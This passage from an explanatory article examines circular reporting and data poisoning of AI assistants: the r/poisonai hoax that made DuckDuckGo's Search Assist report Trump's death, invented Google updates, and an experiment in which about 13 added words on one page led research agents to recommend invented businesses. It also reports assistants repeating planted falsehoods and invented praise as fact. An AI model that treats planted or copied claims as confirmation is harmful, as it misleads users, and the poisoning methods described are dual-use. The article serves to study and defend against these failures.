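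Nobody knows c for a forum thread, but one can try several values and see whether the conclusion changes. By the formula, five reports make the battery rumor more likely true than false only if c is below about 0.34. Someone who thinks the weather could easily explain the short running times should therefore not believe the rumor yet, even without a precise estimate of c.

### Why a loop is worse than copying

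In a closed loop, unlike in the cases so far, the assistant's confidence in a claim affects how often people repost it, and the reposts then raise the assistant's confidence.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant treats every repost as a new observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. After the one real report, it gives the claim a 17% probability. Below 20%, it mentions the claim only as something an owner suspects, and one reader reposts it. Between 20% and 80%, it states the claim more confidently, and two readers repost it. Above 80%, it states the claim as fact, and three readers repost it. The table compares this loop with plain copying, where one person reposts the claim each round regardless of the assistant's estimate.

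| Round | Reposts added in the loop | Assistant's probability in the loop | Assistant's probability with plain copying | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 46% | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 93% | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.9% | 93% | 17% |

The first round is the same in both cases. After that, confidence is higher in the loop because the assistant counts its own earlier confidence as part of the evidence. By the third round, the assistant has seven reports of one lamp and is almost certain.

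Even an imperfect discount slows this down a great deal. If the same assistant used the formula with c at 0.5, it would reach 25%, 33% and then 36%. These figures are still too high, since pure relays call for a c of 1, but they would never exceed 46%, however many times the loop repeated.

In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, people's trust in each round is 60% of its previous value plus 40% of the model's current confidence, so a confident answer continues to affect reposting in later rounds. They measure confidence as the distance from an even chance in either direction, so confident denials also increase reposting. If the batteries really had changed and an assistant wrongly dismissed the complaint, a loop could entrench the denial in the same way. The arithmetic shows what happens if assistants count copies as evidence, but experiments are needed to determine how far real assistants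 do so.

### Data incest in sensor networks and social learning

Engineers call this kind of double counting "data incest". *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003) defines it as using identical information several times as if it were independent, and warns that this usually raises confidence in a biased estimate.

*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, gives an example in which two sensors follow moving objects. The first sensor sends its data directly to a main computer and also to a second computer, which combines them with the other sensor's data and passes the result to the main one. The main computer thus receives the first sensor's data twice, the second time mixed with new data, and reports the objects' positions with unrealistically little uncertainty. Anyone who judged the network by its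 stated uncertainty would prefer it to a sound one. Deleting the link from the first sensor to the second computer solves the problem, because the first sensor's data then reach the main computer by only one route.

Nobody can delete links between forums in this way, and people make the problem harder by passing on their conclusions without the observations behind them. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, give the example of a woman who rates a restaurant as excellent. A second diner sees her rating, eats there and also gives it a good rating. The woman takes this as confirmation and enters another good rating. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles think a fair website would have told her that her own rating had influenced the second diner's.

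In one experiment, 36 students worked in pairs to judge which of two grids of circles had the larger average size. They answered repeatedly, and before each answer they could see their partner's last one. In 79% of 1,658 trials, one student's answer could have influenced the partner and then come back to the student as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and someone also changed their mind. But the students did not record what they privately saw, so the experiment can't show that counting the same evidence twice caused the changes. The 79% measures how often the opportunity for double counting arose, and a high figure is unsurprising when two people keep looking at each other's answers. A forum thread creates the same opportunity whenever its members read answers from an assistant that reads the thread.

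### The cost of discarding too much

The second diner in the restaurant example did eat there, so the rating was partly a repeat of the first one and partly a report of a separate meal. A website that deleted it as a copy would lose the information about that meal.

The same can happen with the lamps if five owners test their batteries separately and all post in one forum thread. An assistant that counts each website or thread once would give the rumor a 17% probability, when the evidence supports 98%. This mistake is as large as double counting, but in the other direction. It does more harm where evidence is scarce, as in a data void, because everyone who has seen the product may belong to the same forum.

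Shao and colleagues calculated how much error results from keeping only the earliest report from each source. In their hypothetical cases, two sources each made three reports. When errors in reports from the same source were independent, the rule's probabilities had a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. When those errors had a correlation of 0.6, the figure was still about 11 points. It fell to zero only when all reports from a source were identical. Rules for combining reports therefore have to account for how much the reports overlap.

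Separate readings of one document deserve more weight than copies of a single reading, but less than separate observations. Suppose several people read a battery's capacity from the same blurry photograph of its label. Comparing their readings can correct individual mistakes, but if the label is wrong, no number of readings will reveal it. The document's accuracy therefore limits how much rereading can help.

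Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. The model had to work out a total from three figures, and the total in each memo differed somewhat from the true revenue. Bara then combined the model's answers into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of cases with one reading, but in only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo treated as independent, because the extra readings narrowed the range but made the estimate hardly more accurate.

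When 16 reports came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent was correct, and the range contained the true revenue in 92.7% of cases. A method that accounted for which memo each report came from did equally well. So the problem in the first test came from the reports sharing a single memo, not from their number.

The method that tracked the memos was still overconfident when it combined many readings of one memo. It assumed that each reading made new mistakes, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes, and the errors of repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719. Applying Clemen and Winkler's formula to Bara's measurements shows that 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 2.8 if the mistakes had been new each time. Correcting for this brought the ranges back to between 94% and 95.3%, although Bara decided to test the correction only after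 seeing the simpler method fail. The result comes from one small model and artificial memos, so the 1.2 may not apply elsewhere, but asking the same assistant about the same page again is still a poor way to get a second opinion.

### When different models agree

Agreement from a different company's assistant may not be independent confirmation, because both assistants may well have found the same posts online. Even without searching, two models can make the same mistake because their developers trained them on much of the same text or used similar methods.

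In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, this happened about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, mostly with nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

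Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Someone who cross-checks an answer with the two best assistants may therefore find that both fail on the same questions.

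Random guessing is a low bar for this comparison, because even models with nothing in common would tend to pick the more plausible wrong options. This matters for explaining the overlap, but less for judging whether agreement is good evidence. If both models are likely to pick the same wrong answer, their agreement is weak confirmation whatever the reason. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as c in the formula. It rules out treating the two models as independent, but it doesn't show how much to discount their agreement.

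Errors also pass more easily between models that are prone to the same mistakes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that was sometimes wrong. The models accepted a wrong suggestion more readily if it was a mistake they already tended to make. An assistant is therefore least likely to catch another assistant's error when both tend to make it.

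A model can also count the same lamp twice without seeing a repost, if it learned from the cyclist's forum post in training and then finds that post by searching. Training may already have raised its estimate from 5% to 17%, and multiplying the odds by 4 when it finds the post then raises the estimate to 46%.

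## Tracing a claim back to its first report

The calculations in the previous section need to know which reports took the claim from which, and no formula can supply that. Someone has to trace the claim. When the claim comes from an assistant, its citations give a starting point, and the work goes best in this order:

1. List every source the answer cites. Save the answer as well, with its date and the exact question, because the same question may get a different answer tomorrow.
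2. Date each source. A page can't have copied one that didn't exist yet. Authors can edit pages or backdate them, so an archived copy is better evidence than the date at the top.
3. Find out what each source relies on. Links and credits come first. Where there are none, look for odd details that two pages share.
4. Mark the sources whose authors had their own access to the facts, for example because they saw the event or measured something. A phrase such as "people familiar with the matter" only claims access.
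5. Draw the lineage, with an arrow from each report to those that took the claim from it. Use a dotted arrow for any link that is a guess.
6. Count the origins and ignore the number of pages.
7. Grade each origin, for instance with the letters and numbers of the Admiralty code.

Grading comes last because a good grade on a relay is worthless. Someone who grades first may see a respectable name and stop there.

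### The rabies hoax on DuckDuckGo

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a detailed account of President Donald Trump's death from rabies, though he was alive. The account came from Search Assist, a feature that puts a short machine-written answer among the search results. The technology site Futurism reported it first, with a screenshot. Someone had searched for "when did trump die of rabies". According to the answer, Trump had died on June 7, Vice President JD Vance had died of the disease before him, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had advised unconventional treatments.

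Gray (2026) writes in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* that users got this answer when they asked whether the president was dead, but the screenshot shows only a question that already assumes his death. The difference matters a lot for retrieval because ordinary news about Trump is unlikely to mention rabies, so a search for both finds the hoax and little else. The question created a data void even though Trump himself is covered heavily.

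Accounts differ on which pages the answer cited. Futurism's screenshot shows two, one on wkna49.com and one on abcnews.com. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of AI failures, names the same two. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the chatbot took its information from Reddit, and credits Futurism for this. But Futurism had traced the hoax itself back to Reddit, and Tom's Guide seems to have turned that into a claim about what the chatbot cited.

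The screenshot settles the question. The incident record matches it but is hardly independent evidence, because Futurism's article is one of the three reports it lists. DuckDuckGo also states in its help pages that Search Assist always links to one or two sources, which is consistent with the two citations. Search Assist may still have fetched Reddit posts without citing them.

The Reddit group r/poisonai dates from January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. Its members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI models will repeat them. According to Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026), earlier efforts included claims that blue whales are orange and that bricks grow into houses if watered. The false claim that Vance had died of rabies became the favorite. Members wrote obituaries, forged a Truth Social post by Trump, and filled the comments with feigned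 grief. Some complained that AI models were dismissing the death as satire, so at least some assistants had got it right.

Shared details connect the next page in the chain, the WKNA49 article, to the group. Gray quotes a Reddit post in which Trump dies on "Sunday, June 7, 2026" because Kennedy told him that a bite from Vance would make him immortal and give him superpowers. In the post, Kennedy's evidence is an article he wrote at 14, in red crayon, on a Waffle House coloring sheet. In the WKNA49 article, which Tom's Guide quotes, Kennedy promises the same superpowers based on "literature Kennedy produced during his youth" about infections that make people immortal.

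Two writers are unlikely to have invented this separately, so either one text derives from the other or both derive from an earlier post. Which text came first is less certain, because Gray gives no date for the Reddit post. The crayon looks like the original joke and the "literature" like a serious paraphrase of it, but a Reddit user could also have read the article and added the crayon. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), which relays Futurism's findings, reports that the site took its story from r/poisonai. The group's many posts about Vance make that likely, but this link still gets a dotted arrow.

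| Report | Date | What it relied on | Own access to facts about Trump's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/poisonai posts | Uncertain; one gives June 7 as the day of death | Invention | None |
| WKNA49 article | June 7, according to Tom's Guide | Probably the r/poisonai posts | None, though it mentions "sources familiar with the situation" |
| ABC News story | By June 25 | The real death of an Ohio man from rabies | None; Trump does not appear in it |
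| Search Assist answer | By June 25 | The WKNA49 article, with the ABC News story cited beside it | None |

The claim passed from the Reddit posts to WKNA49 and from there to the answer. The posts are its only origin, and it was invented there, so nobody observed what it describes. The posts rate E5 on the Admiralty scales, E because the group exists to post falsehoods and 5 because everything else known about Trump contradicts the claim.

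The ABC News story is not part of the lineage because it is about a different man. The story is genuine, and its publisher would normally earn a good letter. The search probably returned it because it was the closest real story about a death from rabies. It is the most misleading part of the answer for a reader who checks only the names of the sources, because it puts a national broadcaster's name next to the hoax.

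A quicker check in this case was to look for other reports. If a US president had died on June 7, news organizations around the world would have reported it by June 25. Search Assist had only one obscure site and a story about somebody else. For an event this big, the absence of reports is nearly conclusive evidence that it didn't happen. The same check wouldn't work for the Veldra 3, because newspapers don't cover bicycle lamp batteries.

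### What WKNA49 is, and what the wrong grade does

Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel" that had reported Trump's death as if it were real. Futurism had written only that the article looked like the work of a local broadcaster in West Virginia. Spider's Web says the site impersonates a local news outlet, and Jezebel calls it a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. Both rely on Futurism, so they count as one opinion about the site.

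The article itself supports that opinion. It calls Trump "the former president" although he was in office at the time, an odd mistake for a newsroom. Punto Informatico's *DuckDuckGo sostiene che Trump sia morto per la rabbia* reports that the article also has Pope Leo XIV helping to prepare the state funeral. WKNA49 is therefore a fake outlet, though the claim that AI writes most of it is still only an impression.

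Tom's Guide had evidently seen the article's text, since it quotes a passage. A reader can learn what an author claims from the page itself, but has to search separately to find out who runs the site, for example by looking for named staff, a street address or an entry in the government's list of licensed stations.

A reader can reject a story about rabies and superpowers without grading its source correctly, but with a more ordinary claim, the grade decides the outcome. Suppose WKNA49 reported that a small-town mayor had resigned, and that the odds of this were 1 to 99 beforehand. A real station that calls the town hall might be 200 times as likely to run the story if it is true as if it is false, so its report would raise the probability from 1% to about 67%. A site that automatically rewrites Reddit posts would run the story either way, so its article would add no evidence beyond the post.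 If the post was a joke, the probability would stay at 1%.

The wrong grade also leads readers to misjudge what went wrong. If a professional newsroom had fallen for the joke, the journalists would be mostly at fault, and Search Assist's mistake in trusting them would be understandable. But the outlet between the joke and Search Assist was fake, so perhaps no one ever tried to check the story.

The mistake may already have spread. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. An AI system wrote the description, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. According to the entry, the false information spread through several routes, "including by a news channel". The most likely source of those words is Tom's Guide, although the entry does not credit it. Anyone who now searches for WKNA49 can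 find a technology magazine and an intergovernmental body's database that both seem to call it a news channel, probably because of one reporter's misreading.

### The company's response

Punto Informatico wrote on June 26 that DuckDuckGo had not commented but that the answer no longer appeared. DuckDuckGo later described Search Assist as "deliberately tricked", according to the AI Incident Database, and said it had fixed the result and planned updates.

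This is a fair description of what r/poisonai set out to do. It doesn't explain why the system relied on an unknown site for the death of a president, or why it cited an article that never mentions him. It is also unclear whether the people behind WKNA49 knew the story was a hoax. If their site copies popular posts automatically, the hoax started deliberately on Reddit but spread from there through carelessness.

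DuckDuckGo seems to fix such errors one at a time. In August, after a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly coped well with foreign propaganda, a DuckDuckGo spokesperson said that the company asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That works for a hoax that makes headlines, but users might never complain about a wrong release year for a watch.

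The claim that DuckDuckGo made this mistake can also be traced back, and to much better sources. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) credits Futurism, as do Jezebel, Spider's Web and Punto Informatico, so together with Futurism they count as one report here. DuckDuckGo's admission counts as a second, because the company could examine its own system and had no reason to admit an error it hadn't made.

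There is less evidence about another search engine, Brave. Antipov (2026) reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that Brave's AI also repeated the story of Vance's death. A Brave representative replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth and that users should check the sources, but did not deny the error.

None of these accounts describes circular reporting, because none includes a later answer that drew on the first one. If WKNA49 does run on AI, one machine rewrote a joke and another cited the result, which adds a step but is still one-way laundering.

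### A Google update that never happened

Nobody seems to have planned the next case. *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), by lilyraynyc, a search-engine optimization specialist, begins with her asking the AI search engine Perplexity about news in her field. Perplexity answered that Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update." Core updates are broad changes to how Google ranks pages. She knew at once that the claim was false, because Google had not named its core updates for years and she would have received many messages about a real one.

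Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-generated. Only Google knows directly whether an update has happened, although website owners can see changes in their traffic. There had been no update, so neither agency could have observed one. The claim probably has a single origin, because two authors are unlikely to invent the same name for an update in the same month, but nobody has identified the page where it first appeared.

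Her "working theory" is that a language model made up a detail while writing an article, and automated sites then copied it from one another until it had citations. ChatGPT and Google's own AI features later described the Google update as real too. When she questioned a model further, it seemed to have information that the update did not exist. The false claim apparently came from retrieval, and the information the model already had should have kept it from repeating the claim.

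In her view, these systems mistake repetition for consensus. Her own experiment suggests that even repetition may be unnecessary. In January 2026 she published an AI-generated article about another nonexistent update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews repeated the story, although her site was the only source. The result shows that one page can be enough in a data void, but it can't show whether additional copies influence the system.

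The AI Overview also connected the pizza to a real event, Google's trouble with questions about pizza in 2024. As with the Ohio man's death, a true story lent support to a false one.

She wondered whether her site's good reputation had helped, but a BBC journalist got much the same result on a personal site with few visitors. He published an article ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google replied that such data voids can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in these cases.

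Assistants can do some of this tracing themselves. ChatGPT repeated her January invention but noted that it did not match Google's formal communications, in effect checking the claim against the one source with direct knowledge. In the spring of 2026, she watched a more capable paid version of ChatGPT research a real update and limit some of its searches to the pages of two people known for their expertise on core updates. Neither works for Google, but both study the effects of its updates, which makes them better sources than a blog that paraphrases other blogs.

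The September case may contain a closed loop. She writes that the false articles are still online and that new articles keep drawing on them, but she does not trace any of them to an assistant's answer. Every link between the first invention and Perplexity's two sources is inferred. In the January test, the origin is certain because she planted the claim. She deleted the article after learning that feeds and scraper sites, which copy other sites automatically, were circulating it.

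### Grokipedia as a source for ChatGPT

Readers have to guess that a machine wrote the pages on WKNA49 and the agency blogs. The company xAI, by contrast, is open about using AI to write all of the articles in its online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Readers can request changes but not make them. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* relays a report by The Guardian that GPT-5.2, then the newest model in ChatGPT, sometimes cited Grokipedia on less common subjects, such as Iranian politics and the British historian Richard Evans.

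An encyclopedia's information about Iranian politics is second-hand, so the trace has to continue to whatever the Grokipedia article cites. If the article cites nothing for the claim, the claim has no known origin, and the fourth step of the procedure leaves an empty column.

Two links remain uncertain. ChatGPT may have answered from memory and added the citation afterward, and it is unclear where Grokipedia's model found the claim. There is no sign that anyone planted it.

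In the reported cases, claims pass in one direction, from one company's AI to another's. A full loop would require ChatGPT's answers to reach the pages that Grokipedia's model reads, and Tom's Hardware describes no case of this. But one-way copying can still mislead a careful user. Someone who asks Grok about Richard Evans and then checks with ChatGPT may believe that two companies' systems agree, when ChatGPT has looked up what Grok's maker published.

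### Kevin Roose and "feral" gossip

The procedure works worst when an assistant answers from training, because there are no citations to list. In 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times, wrote about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Friends later sent him screenshots of unrelated chatbots attacking him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote "I hate Kevin Roose" at the end of a longer rant about manipulation.

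The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler treat this as gossip, which they understand as talk between two parties that judges an absent third. They call it "feral" when it passes from machine to machine. People who hear an implausible rumor may object, but Krueger and Osler argue that no such check exists between machines, so a mild criticism could grow harsher with every step. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Quietly Trading Gossip About People With Zero Fact-Checking* summarizes their argument and credits the site StudyFinds for drawing attention to it.

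The screenshots are reasonable evidence that the chatbots produced these remarks, but how the models picked up the hostility is a guess. Krueger and Osler suggest that online commentary about the Bing episode entered the training data of later models. That would explain the hostility without any gossip between machines. Human critics may have called Roose's reporting sensational, in which case Gemini was repeating their opinions. The screenshots also don't show escalation. Llama's rant is harsher than Gemini's criticism, but showing that one grew out of the other would require finding Gemini's words, or something derived from them, in Llama's training data.

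If the commentary included the Bing chatbot's remarks about Roose, and later models learned their hostility from those remarks, then training did create a loop. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without access to the training data. Nothing suggests that anyone did it on purpose. The case is also a weaker example of false confirmation than the others, because the two chatbots expressed a similar attitude rather than confirming a particular fact.

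### A loop that a company confirmed

The clearest closed loop among these cases involves xAI's chatbot Grok. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, and the phrase became a meme. Later that month, xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, gave offensive answers when users asked for its surname. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme.

The reporting was circular in this case. Grok's original posts and later answers were public, and the company, which could see what the model had searched for, supplied the link between them. Users had provoked and mocked the original posts, but there is no indication that they spread the meme to change Grok's later answers.

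xAI did have an interest in this explanation, because a bad search result is less embarrassing than a model that chose the name without help. The account is still plausible, since a search for Grok's surname in July 2025 would have found little except the meme. The case shows that a loop can close within days. It can't show how a loop affects belief in a fact about the world, because a chatbot's surname is whatever its maker decides, and no series of reports had built up that looked like confirmation.

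For factual claims, the evidence for closed loops is weaker than the evidence for one-way laundering. The DuckDuckGo case shows laundering from an invented source to a confident answer, though one link is inferred. The September update is the best candidate for a factual loop, but evidence for the middle step is missing. To confirm such a loop, an investigator would need a saved answer containing an error, a later page shown to have taken the error from that answer, and a second answer that relied on the page.

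The first of these is the hardest to get. Lawfare points out that outsiders find false claims in chatbot answers practically untraceable, because the conversations are private and leave no post to flag. Assistants' answers also have no public history like Wikipedia's, so a closed loop would usually look like an ordinary error on a page. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that loops are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common.

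## Measuring how far assistants depend on community pages

Tracing a claim explains only one answer, so researchers measure an assistant's general exposure by asking it many questions and counting its sources. The simplest measure is the share of those sources that users wrote. Outsiders can usually count only the pages an assistant cites, but with open-source systems they can also log the pages it fetches. Another measure, recurrence, is the fraction of questions on a topic for which the same page appears. If one Reddit thread appears for eight of ten questions, its recurrence is 0.8, and eight agreeing answers may depend on a single post. Researchers also estimate the share of cited pages that AI wrote, since a closed loop usually passes through such a page.

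None of these figures measures error. Owners are the best source on how long a bicycle lamp runs, so a high share of user-written pages may be appropriate for that question.

### User-written pages in research agents

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured research agents' use of user-written pages. These agents run a series of searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers asked three open-source agents and two commercial ones 176 questions on 11 topics where people often want other customers' advice, such as canceling Xfinity internet service, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. They counted pages on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-written.

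| Agent | User-written share of fetched pages | User-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-written pages that each open agent fetched. The true shares of user-written pages are probably higher, because the eight platforms don't include X or smaller forums, such as Xfinity's customer forum, which some reports cited. OpenAI's agent cited only three user-written pages in 176 reports. It may have read more without citing them, but nobody outside the company can check.

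The assistants often returned to the same pages for different questions on a topic. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each open agent fetched at least one user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink fetched one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Gemini cited another video 19 times across the 33 questions about Xfinity.

All 176 questions came from 16 starting questions, each of which a model had rephrased ten times. The recurrence figures therefore mainly show that agents often return to the same page when a question is reworded. This matters to anyone who rewords a question to check an answer, but the figures are weaker evidence that one page affects many different questions.

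Switching to another agent helps only partly. Co-STORM and STORM, which use the same search service, shared 37 recurring user-written pages, about a fifth of all those either agent found.

### What one altered page did

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a change to one page in each topic without altering the real web. Their software intercepted the open agents' searches and added about 13 words to the result for the user-written page that had turned up most often. The added words recommended an invented product, service or business.

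| Share of all runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered page turned up | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| The report cited it | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| The report mentioned the invented name | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The higher range in the paper's abstract, 38% to 51%, covers only the runs in which the altered page turned up. No report mentioned an invented name in the other runs, so the added words clearly caused the mentions.

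The agents' other sources did little to keep invented names out of the reports. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the added passages made up at most 4% of the text they fetched. Between 18% and 31% of the reports still mentioned the invented name. One OmniThink report described an invented Austin restaurant, Sol Azteca, as "consistently highlighted by locals". This praise was also invented and came from the added passage, but the report cited the websites of two real restaurants, which made it look as if competitors had confirmed it.

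STORM mentioned an invented roadside assistance service every time it retrieved the altered page, but never mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of an unknown currency, though each topic had too few questions to settle this.

After moderators of a supplements forum reported real manipulation of this kind, the researchers also tried 460 questions about supplements with little reliable evidence behind them. Co-STORM mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports, which is a lower rate than for restaurants but a more serious mistake.

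All three open agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be more careful. The researchers did not test the commercial agents because that would have required publishing falsehoods on the real web. Gemini's 12.1% therefore shows that user-written pages reach its reports, but does not measure how often it would repeat a made-up claim.

### The cost of blocking user-written pages

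One remedy is to keep agents away from community platforms. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on the same 176 questions with all eight platforms blocked. The agent did not search for replacement pages, so it worked from an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Another language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth on a scale from 1 to 5. The average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a score for source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

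The researchers conclude that blocking lowers quality, but the drop they measured is tiny. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes and that the variety score misses much of what makes personal accounts distinctive. This is plausible. A report on canceling Xfinity could get a good grade for coverage and still lack details only customers know, such as which department actually processes the request. But the test did not measure whether the reports became less accurate or useful, so the full harm from blocking is unknown.

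Blocking is also a crude defense against circular reporting, because it removes whole websites rather than individual claims. In the Veldra story, this blocklist would remove the Reddit post but leave the posts on X and the cycling forum. A longer list that covered forums would also remove the report of the two-hour running time, which is the only thing anyone observed. If a blog had copied the rumor, the agent would still see the blog's copy but not the original post, which hedged the claim with "maybe".

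### Other assistants and other subjects

The figures for research agents don't apply to every product. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 questions from Reddit posts asking for advice. When searching was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched the web for only 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. Across all tests, including those that required a search, only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit, even though every question came from there.

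Gemini seems to depend on Reddit more than ChatGPT does. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted nearly 400,000 citations over 90 days and found that 13% of Gemini's led to Reddit, while 64% of ChatGPT's led to brands' own websites. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) also found that Gemini's answers to political questions drew on many sources that outsiders can easily add text to.

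How much assistants cite community pages also depends on the subject. For questions about politics, health and the environment, *Synthetic Sources?* found that Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube together made up only about 6% of four assistants' citations. Government sites, research publishers and international organizations were much more prominent.

These low shares are compatible with an industry analysis, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that ranked Reddit as the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Assistants spread their citations over thousands of sites, so even the most cited site can have a small share. Wikipedia led the list in *Synthetic Sources?* with 3.6%.

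Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, compared the app and web versions of four Chinese assistants and found that the two versions shared only about half of their source websites. Nearly 40% of the citations appeared in the list of sources but not in the answer itself, so counting listed pages can overstate their influence. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) supports the same conclusion for political questions. When an answer closely matched a cited page, that page was more often a primary source or one that outsiders could not easily edit.

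### Cited pages that AI wrote

*Synthetic Sources?*, by Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos, also estimated how many of the cited pages were written by AI. The researchers used the ordinary web pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ask them 712 questions that people had previously asked other AI systems. The four assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154.

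The researchers ran each text through Pangram, a commercial detector trained on examples of human and machine writing. Pangram rated 3,056 pages, or 16%, as "likely" or "highly likely" to be AI-generated. The researchers left out another 283 pages that it rated only "possibly" AI-generated.

They had first tested the detector on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022 and 200 that recent models had generated, and it classified all of them correctly. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, assuming AI wrote all 105. The 16% is therefore probably too low. If the detector missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

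By the study's counts, the detector flagged about 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited and about 27% of those Copilot cited. Few of the flagged pages came from community platforms. Reddit accounted for 61 and Wikipedia for 15, together 2.5% of the total. The rest came from more than 1,700 other websites, most of which contributed one page. Blocking forums would therefore do little to keep AI-written text out of answers.

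AI-written text can still contain new observations. The detector flagged 44 pages in a US government archive of medical research, but a scientist who uses a model to polish a paper may still be reporting new measurements. The site factually.co is a better candidate for circular reporting. It calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", and the detector flagged all 28 of its cited pages. Copilot cited 21 of them in answers about politics, so it was using another AI tool's output as evidence.

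### When assistants resist false claims

An assistant can read a bad page without repeating its claims. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russian, Chinese or Iranian sources had spread since December 2025. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots correctly rebutted the stories about three-quarters of the time.

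The AI summaries above search results did worse, though together they rebutted the stories more often than not. Google's usually succeeded and Bing's usually failed. NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary lists of links. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the links did, but the summaries left one unchallenged more often. The comparison favored the lists of links, because a list passed if even one relevant link on the first page did not repeat the story, whether or not anyone would click it.

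In one answer about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted, as an investigator would, that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". Meta AI did worse with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

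Researchers disagree about why assistants sometimes repeat such stories. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. It suspected "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with articles so that AI models will absorb them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) by asking four chatbots 13 questions eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

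Almost all of the 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. If the flood of articles had influenced the chatbots generally, they should also have cited Pravda sites when asked about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations more to data voids than to deliberate seeding.

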